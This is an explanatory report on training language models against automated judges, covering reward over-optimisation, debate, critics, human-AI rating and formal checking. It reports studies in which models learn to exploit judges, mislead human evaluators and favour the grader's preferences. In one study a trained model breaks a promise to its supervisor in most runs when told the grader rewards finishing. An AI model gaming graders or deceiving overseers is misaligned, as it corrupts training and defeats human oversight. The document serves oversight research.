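Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, 29% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong in an unusual way that the judge never notices. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of the ordinary wrong ones and all the unusual ones. It therefore agrees with the ground truth 89% of the time, which would look respectable in most of the studies described so far.

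In the simple form of training the developer uses, the model writes a large batch of answers, the judge accepts or rejects each one, and the developer trains the model to produce each kind of answer as often as it appears among the accepted answers. Each round therefore multiplies each kind's share by its acceptance rate divided by the average acceptance rate. In the first round, the share of unusual wrong answers grows by a factor of 1/0.669, or about 1.5.

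| Rounds of training | Right answers | Ordinary wrong answers | Unusual wrong answers | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 66.9% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 90.1% |
| 20 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 91.1% |
| 40 | 50.9% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 94.9% |
| 50 | 26.5% | 0.0% | 73.5% | 97.3% |

The training works very well for three rounds. After that, the model gets steadily worse while the judge accepts a growing share of its answers. By round 50, the judge agrees with the ground truth only 24% of the time. The judge hasn't changed, but its agreement rate also depends on which answers it grades, and training has changed those answers.

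Testing the judge beforehand might not have revealed the problem, because 100 randomly chosen answers from the model's original output have a 37% chance of including none of the unusual ones.

Real training shifts a model's habits gradually, and learning one kind of answer affects other kinds, so the takeover could be much faster or slower than in the table, or might not happen.

### Why false positives do more harm

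A judge can also reject a right answer, which is a *false negative*. Suppose the unusual 1% had been right answers in a style the judge always rejects. They would disappear after one round, and the model would give its right answers in some other style, so the developer would lose a little variety. A false positive is worse because the model can keep being rewarded for the same wrong answer.

But false negatives also do harm. In the example, the unusual answers take over only because the judge rejects a tenth of the right ones. If it accepted them all, the unusual answers would level off at 1.4%. On hard tasks, where a model seldom finds a right answer, rejecting the few it does find can leave it with nothing to learn from. A developer who makes a judge stricter to remove false positives therefore has to check that it still accepts right answers.

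### How far a score can be pushed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of this rise and fall. Asking people to grade answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers treated a 6-billion-parameter model's scores as correct. That model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized for a smaller judge's score and tracked how the large model's score changed.

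They pushed in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-n, involves no training of the candidate. The model writes n answers and the judge picks its favourite. In both cases the true score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, the gain followed the formula

true gain = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones. (It is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The constant α sets how fast the true score rises at the start, and β sets how soon the judge's errors overtake the improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the best result comes from choosing among about 150 answers, and a developer who chose among more would get worse ones. For reinforcement learning the formula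 is d(α − β log d), which bends downwards more gently.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they tested it on up to 60,000. This suggests that a developer could estimate the peak from the early part of a run, but only if they have true scores to fit the curve to.

Larger judges and more training data both raised the true score that a model could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, judges of every size were barely better than chance. A larger candidate gained less from training because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's. This mildly eases the concern that more capable models will exploit a judge sooner, although the comparison covered only two candidate sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

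Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the true score the model reached at a given distance from the starting point, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random errors alone would not easily explain the fall in the true score. If a judge's score were the true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, choosing outputs with higher scores would always improve quality, though by less than the score rose. For example, if quality and noise varied equally, half of any gain in the score would be real. Since the true score eventually dropped, either the noise was more extreme or the judge made errors in a pattern that the model could learn.

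*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the judge's score lowers the true one. It notes that Rafailov and colleagues found the same inverted U in 2024 with methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, so training without a judge's score does not avoid the problem. Gao's exact numbers matter less today because the models were versions of GPT-3 and the "true" score came from another model.

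### When people are the final judge

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would notice if a model had learned to exploit its judge. They used two tasks that have known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

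The researchers trained the models on automatic rewards designed to reflect human approval. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded a model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

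People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program, and could write and run tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely changed how often the models were right.

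| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares results on the same questions. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

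The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540). Depending on the set-up, 71% to 90% of them made more errors after the training, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train models on the correct answers, the models became more accurate and their mistakes fooled people much less often, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

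These evaluators worked under severe time limits. Three minutes is not enough to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), and experts without a time limit might have caught many more errors. The programming reward was also cruder than most developers would choose. But the models learned to satisfy an automatic imitation of human approval, and what they learned also worked on real people who had no part in the training. A developer who trains a judge on hurried human ratings and then has similar people spot-check the results does not have an independent check. Wen and colleagues say that they might be misled too.

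### Learning what the grader wants

A model trained on grades might also pick up a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. This habit is hard to detect because it leads to good behaviour whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the habit from good behaviour by changing what models believed about their grader.

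The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The difference in how often the two copies used the first style shows whether the model favours the grader's preference or the users'. The grader and users had to prefer different styles because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a model that reads about the grader's preference in its prompt may recognise that it is being tested.

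They applied this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, models from later stages sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with European law. Results changed little for conflicts that did not involve the grader, which suggests that later models had not simply become better at learning from documents. Of the four main tests, two clearly showed the increase in siding with the grader and two gave mixed results.

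In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and finishing the task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents always gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late model already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the gap comes from how sharply it changed once it believed that honesty would earn reward. That is reassuring only if every important situation has a reliable grader. Such a model could pass a safety test because it recognised that it was being tested.

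Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three of four tests it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model. They also tested models that outside researchers had trained to cheat for reward. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, such training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

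Not every model trained this way develops the habit. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This single attempt, made during a training course, can't show whether Olmo's training was too limited to produce the habit or whether the o3 run was unusual.

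### Why such habits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework on different training pipelines and models. They want researchers to be able to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and to find the pressures that spread unwanted traits so that developers can deal with the cause.

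One argument of this kind is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

Training on a wider variety of subjects weakens narrow tricks for fooling the judge, but leaves the general habit of working out what the judge wants as strong as before. If training covers 100 subjects equally, a trick that works only on geometry problems can earn extra reward just 1% of the time, while working out what the judge wants can earn it on all 100 subjects. This is a problem for developers, who commonly add variety to stop a model from learning narrow tricks.

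A mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, supports this argument. In the model, reasoning about reward dominated by the end of training if the training was varied enough, even when such reasoning was very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplied the variety needed by roughly the same factor. The model explains how reward-seeking could spread, but Olmo's result shows that it may not spread in a particular training run.

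### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can use rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which lets them train models on work that has no single correct answer. Any gap in the rubric, or mistake in applying it, then directly affects training. In the earlier warfarin example, a judge that missed the dangerous dose would have scored the answer 0.5 instead of 0.1, which could teach the model to give similar answers more often.

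*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a thorough attempt to make rubric rewards reliable. The team trained a judge to grade a model's mathematical proofs against a rubric. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scores 0. Rewarding only correct final answers would not have worked, because many of the problems have no numerical answer and a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning.

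Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and the judge learned to match their scores through reinforcement learning. For each proof, the judge received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its score and s was the experts' score. Because the reward depended only on the scores, the judge could receive full reward for correctly giving a bad proof 0 even if it invented the faults it listed. Training could therefore teach the judge to exploit its reward, just as a candidate model can learn to exploit a judge's errors.

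### A second judge to check the first

To close this gap, the team trained a second model to read the judge's report and check whether the faults it listed existed and justified the score. Experts again supplied the training examples. The judge's reward then became its score for accuracy multiplied by the second model's mark for the report, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero. The average mark for the judge's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy at scoring proofs stayed the same.

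That improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 0.96 came from the second judge, whose marks the training was designed to raise. The reports may well have improved as much as the figure suggests, but only a grader not used in the training could confirm it.

With each proof, the candidate also had to write a critique of it and predict its score. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the critique for 24%. A correct proof with an accurate critique earned 1. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the candidate described its flaws accurately, and nothing if the candidate declared it correct. Before this training, the candidate tended to declare its proofs correct even when the judge could easily find faults in them. The new reward gave it an incentive to admit those faults.

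### Retraining the judge as the model improves

As the candidate's proofs improved, some contained errors that the judge missed on a single reading. The team therefore retrained the judge on new proofs in each cycle, which addresses the decline that Singh and colleagues found when judges graded newer models' answers. At first, people labelled the new proofs with help from several of the judge's reports, but later the labelling became automatic.

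The judge read each proof many times. Whenever a reading reported a fault, the second judge assessed the report several times, and a majority of those assessments had to confirm it. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score as its label. If no reading produced a confirmed fault, the label was 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. The method assumes that checking a stated fault is easier than finding one. This is plausible in mathematics, where a step either follows or does not, but it would be harder to confirm that a legal memo is "unpersuasive".

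In the last two cycles, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels matched expert judgement well in quality checks. The judge could still reinforce its own mistakes. If every reading misses an error in a proof, the proof is labelled 1, and the next version of the judge is trained to grade such proofs as correct.

Mathematicians, rather than the judge, graded the model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. The system started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 reports on each proof, then revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds. For every problem that the mathematicians considered fully solved, the proof had passed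 all 64 of the judge's checks. The experiment shows that a model can truly improve by training on a judge's rubric scores, but not how much the second judge contributed.

### Changing what the judge compares

A developer can also change the question the judge answers. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They began with two rewards that scored each investigation on its own. Under both, the auditor learned to earn reward for findings it had not established.

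They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, which was harder to exploit. But an auditor trained only on models with hidden problems can still learn to accuse every model. Rosu and Wang found that they had to include harmless models as well, which made up half of the training in the best version. The auditor's score for avoiding false accusations held at 99.6, and its score for audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model.

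The same precaution should help elsewhere. If a medical model is trained only on cases with a disease, its judge never has to reward it for saying that nothing is wrong, so the model is unlikely to learn when to say so.

### Expert audits outside the training loop

Developers cannot tell from the judge's own scores when training has gone too far, since those scores rise throughout the worked example. They may not be able to tell from ordinary test scores either. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, studied four artificial training environments in which models could learn shortcuts. In some cases, a model's normal performance held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts became harder to remove once the model had learned them, which is a reason to look for them during training, not only at the end.

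Experts can do this by grading a fresh random sample of answers at intervals and keeping their grades out of the reward. If experts had graded 200 answers after round 3 of the example and another 200 after round 20, they would almost certainly have detected the drop from 98% to 89.5%. At an hour and $100 per grade, each check would cost $20,000, far less than having experts supply the reward.

Besides a fresh sample, the experts need enough time, and sources or answer keys where these exist. Otherwise they may approve the same kind of convincing mistakes that Wen's evaluators did. The tasks should also resemble ordinary use, in case the model behaves differently on tasks that look like tests. A developer who tries many versions and keeps the one the experts score highest starts to select for the experts' mistakes too, so the final version needs a set of expert grades that weren't used to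 choose it.

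## Helping a weaker judge with critics, debate and mechanical checks

Expert audits can reveal a judge's mistakes, but they don't improve its judgment. Several methods try to improve it by giving the judge help, usually from a model as capable as the candidate. The helper may be wrong or may be arguing to win, so the judge has to reach a reliable verdict even though the help may mislead it. Researchers first needed a way to test whether judges can do this.

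### Sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who check the result only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that has memorised both medical research and a lot of nonsense from social media. The aim is to find methods that work on the first attempt, because nobody could check the results afterwards if the model outperformed every expert.

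Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts and participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. Some participants answered questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Others were given five minutes per question on QuALITY, a reading test with stories of roughly 5,000 words.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
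| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Unlike Recchia's participants, who did worse than the model they consulted, people with the model beat both the model alone and their own unaided scores. Some learned to check whether the model contradicted itself by asking about each possible answer in a new conversation. On QuALITY, they asked for quotes that they could look up in the story.

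The experiment was easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question. This may have helped them find good strategies, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work. The team also dropped one of the five participants on each task for doing too well alone. Even when the remaining participants' combined vote on MMLU reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

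### Critics

A *critic* is a model that examines another model's answer and tells the judge what is wrong with it. The judge then has to confirm a specific fault, which is often easier than finding one.

William Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), they also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

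In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models, called CriticGPT, to describe problems in model-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

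The critics sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a person to reject good code. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. They mainly helped by throwing out false complaints, so a judge who cannot tell a real fault from an invented one would add little.

### Debate and consultancy

A critic with no opponent can exaggerate. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. If one debater lies, the other is capable enough to expose the lie and wins by doing so. If this works, honesty is the best strategy, and models trained to win debates will learn to be honest.

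Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for its answer unopposed and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In most experiments, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When people played the consultant, judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

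The best-known positive result comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used QuALITY questions with two possible answers. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judges could not. A program marked every quotation that matched the story, so judges knew which quotes were genuine.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
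|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. The debate result is encouraging because training would also push models to be persuasive. But it relied on the verified quotes. The team acknowledges that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which it was right.

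Debate also assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that this depends on the listener. When people were unsure, models were about equally persuasive for true and false claims. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth. The truth also had a smaller advantage when the persuader was a model than when it was a person. A weak judge is often unsure, and so needs an opposing debater who can show what is wrong with a false claim.

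### When the judge can see everything

Khan's judges lacked information, but a judge weaker than the candidate may have all the information and still lack the skill to use it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations on nine tasks. In three, only the debaters could read the source article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw the same material as the debaters.

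Debate beat consultancy throughout. A harder test is whether it beats a judge who answers the question alone. It did when the article was hidden, except with the weakest judge, but judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. On the text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear gain. The weakest judge did worse with debate than without it, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself. Much of the benefit in Khan's study therefore probably came from debaters fetching evidence. (Engels and colleagues' estimate for debate across a large capability gap was also close to guessing.)

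Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also had the stronger model argue for the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, where it argued without an opponent, judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, judges caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected a few more right ones. This tradeoff is usually good for training, because accepting a wrong answer does more harm there than rejecting a right one.

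### Elasky's five pairs

Elasky and colleagues studied why debate helps some judges and not others when nothing is hidden from the judge. In their version of debate, a proposer model writes a solution and defends it. A second copy of the same model acts as critic and can agree or disagree, so neither copy has to argue for a position it would not have taken. A weaker model reads the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends the same solution with no critic.

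The team used 976 programming problems, which can be graded with hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a model must infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid of coloured squares. The table shows how adding a critic changed the judge's macro-F1. The last two columns show how often the judge did some of its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Proposer solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
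|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

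The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The first gain depends partly on the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points when the team simplified them.

Where debate helped, it mostly helped judges reject wrong answers. The Gemini proposer got 45 of the 120 puzzles wrong. Its judge accepted 22 of these after hearing only the proposer's defence, and 10 after hearing the critic as well. The judge rarely rejected a right answer in either case. A one-sided defence makes any answer look better, and a critic gives the judge a specific reason to doubt the wrong ones.

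### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the answer. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pair. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at solving the problems, so that advantage alone was not enough to make it a useful critic.

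The judge also has to check what the critic says. One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching diagram of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The proposer's program treated only totals below n as impossible, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three points, for example, the smallest total is 5, because the whole tree counts as 3 and each of its two end points as 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the problem's examples, which passed, and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge built a new test case, found the error and rejected the program.

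The gpt-oss judge dismissed a correct warning without checking it. Its critic said that a program would fail when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program handled zero as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

These conditions are plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish them. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the study cannot show how much each one matters. A model also labelled which judges had checked for themselves, and nobody compared its labels with a person's. The large drop for gpt-oss, from 82% to 31%, is more convincing than the smaller differences.

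A follow-up test that replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the same 122B model that served as critic supports the first condition. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did nearly as well without a critic. A critic is most useful when a developer cannot use an equally capable model as the judge, for example because the developer does not trust that model to grade its own work.

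A critic can also cause the judge to miss the same errors it misses. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended within 3 points of the critic's. The Claude critic endorsed about half of the wrong solutions written by another copy of the same model. A critic from a different developer might miss fewer errors, but Elasky and colleagues did not test one.

### Why rebuttals added nothing

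Where debate had helped, the arguments exchanged after the critic's first message made no measurable difference, and verdicts with and without them matched 94% to 99% of the time. Once the judge had checked the critic's specific objection, there was little left to settle. Leaving out the later arguments cut the cost of grading a puzzle with the Gemini pair from about $0.49 to $0.13.

When the team used a second proposer defending its own solution in place of the critic, the larger Qwen pair showed no clear gain and the smaller pair did worse, so the benefit did not come simply from giving the judge more to read.

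Elasky and colleagues chose code and puzzles because they could verify every verdict. On such tasks, a critic can prove an answer wrong with a counterexample. A critic of a research proposal might say that the design ignores a confounding factor, and the judge would then need to know whether that factor matters. We don't yet know whether debate helps on tasks like this.

### Training against a critic

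A critic that improves verdicts on finished answers might still fail during training, when the candidate is learning to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult maths problems, with a smaller, fixed Gemini model as the judge. The trained model played both proposer and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes accepting the solution, and the critic's was the rest.

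Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, as in the worked example of training on a flawed judge. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, and accuracy held steady. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Steady accuracy is more valuable than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

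The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs its objections grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The team solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also stops a critic from explaining a complicated error in full. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this. They cite a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the proposer became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

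Rebuttals may also matter more in training than they did in Elasky's tests. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used an even weaker judge, letting the proposer answer the critic made up for the judge's weakness.

### Dividing the work between people and models

In the methods described so far, the judge hears from other models and then gives the whole verdict. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe two ways to combine people with model judges. In *rater assistance*, a person grades with a model's help. In *hybridization*, people and models grade separately, and the developer uses whichever grade is likely to be more accurate on each item.

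*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested both. People and a model with a search engine checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. The model was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the people was right 80.6% of the time. The model checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the people were right more often than the model, 71.3% of the time compared with 60.5%.

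Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3%, because people were 10.8 points better on the 14.6% of sentences they received. The gain may be slightly smaller on new material, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on this same set of sentences.

They then tried nine ways to help the people checking the difficult sentences. Showing the model's search results and selected quotations worked best. With this help, people did better when the model's own verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3% without help) and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict led people to accept its verdict even when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a short debate, avoided that problem but did not improve accuracy. With the quotations and a majority vote, the combined system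 reached 91.3% accuracy.

The best arrangement changed as people gained experience. In a later round, practised raters working individually without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% at the start. Quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the work between people and the model according to the model's confidence still helped, reaching 90.3% accuracy. Developers who use this method must keep measuring both the people and the model, which requires a trusted set of correct verdicts. The method also misses any error the model makes confidently, because those sentences never reach a person.

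Bridgers and colleagues argue that people will still have a role even if models become better at checking facts, because an action matches human values only if people would endorse it. One reader objected that a sufficiently good model could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. The researchers replied that someone would still have to check whether the predictions were right.

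### Oversight as a problem of incentives

These experiments treat the judge mainly as someone who might not know the answer. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, consider a judge whose goals differ from those of the people it works for. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome.

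In their example, the best action is a number θ between 0 and 1. A strong model has access to θ, but its objective favors θ + b, where b is its bias. A weak monitor doesn't have access to θ. It has access to b, perhaps through the strong model's written reasoning, but it has its own bias, w. The human's loss is the squared distance between the action and θ.

The human chooses how much power to give the monitor. The monitor might only be able to approve the strong model or replace its action with a fixed default of ½, or it might be able to limit the strong model's range of actions. With the most power, the monitor sets the strong model's reward, so it can steer the strong model to exactly the action the monitor prefers, θ + w. The table gives the human's average loss for a monitor with a bias of 0.1.

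| Monitor's power | Strong model has no bias | Strong model has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit the range of actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A powerful monitor corrects a biased model but also imposes its own bias on an unbiased one. With these numbers, the human should let the monitor only approve or reject if the chance that the strong model is biased is below about 9%, and should let it set the reward if that chance is above about 12%. Between those values, limiting the range is best.

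Bergemann and colleagues also show how the human can avoid this trade-off. The human writes a menu of rewards, each designed to cancel a particular size of bias, and the monitor reports the strong model's bias by picking one. Each reward also includes a bonus for an extreme action, set so that the strong model takes that action only if the monitor has misreported the strong model's bias. The monitor would lose more from the extreme action than it could gain by misreporting, so it does best by reporting honestly. The human needs to know only the largest bias the monitor might have.

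The proof assumes that the monitor sees the strong model's bias perfectly and that both respond to rewards exactly as the equations describe. Real judges often fail because they misread an answer or share the candidate's mistake, and no reward can make a judge report an error it hasn't noticed. The mathematical model is more useful as a warning against assuming an overseer with more control always serves people better.

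### Letting a program check the answer

For some tasks, a developer can replace the judge with a program that checks the answer mechanically, for example by running code against a set of tests. The size of the capability gap then does not matter, as long as the tests are right.

Benchmark tasks and their tests are often faulty. Elasky and colleagues used models to review BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and flagged problems in 646 of them. One task asked for a series of dates that included both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test expected nine. Another test required three files in the same folder to end up with the same name, which no real file system allows. In an earlier experiment on the unrepaired tasks, debate had seemed to make the judge accept 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. The team traced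 this mostly to faults in the tasks and tests.

Checking only the final answer to a maths problem has a similar weakness. In one of Elasky's trial debates, the critic accepted a crucial step without verifying it, but the final answer was still correct.

A formal proof leaves much less room for this. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a language that a program can read, and the program checks every step against the rules of logic. If the program works properly, a false step cannot pass, however persuasive or capable the author is.

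People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, and a single word can matter. The invariant subspace problem, for example, is whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved way of moving the points of a space around) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Hilbert spaces extend ordinary geometry to any number of dimensions, including infinitely many.

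People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. If someone left out "infinite-dimensional", any operator on a one-dimensional space would be a counterexample, because the only subspaces are zero and the whole space, and both count as trivial. A checker would then accept a proof of a few lines that leaves the original problem unsolved. Leaving out "closed" would also make the question easy, because every operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some nontrivial subspace into itself if the subspace need not be closed. The checker cannot detect either mistake, since it has only the formal statement.

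Reading a statement and its definitions is much less work than following a new proof, so a person who knows the subject well enough to notice a missing word can supervise a stronger mathematician this way. If the developer also uses the checker's verdict as a reward, the candidate should not write the statement, because it could then earn the reward by proving something easier. Nobody yet knows how to state formally what makes a good answer in a medical consultation or a legal memo.
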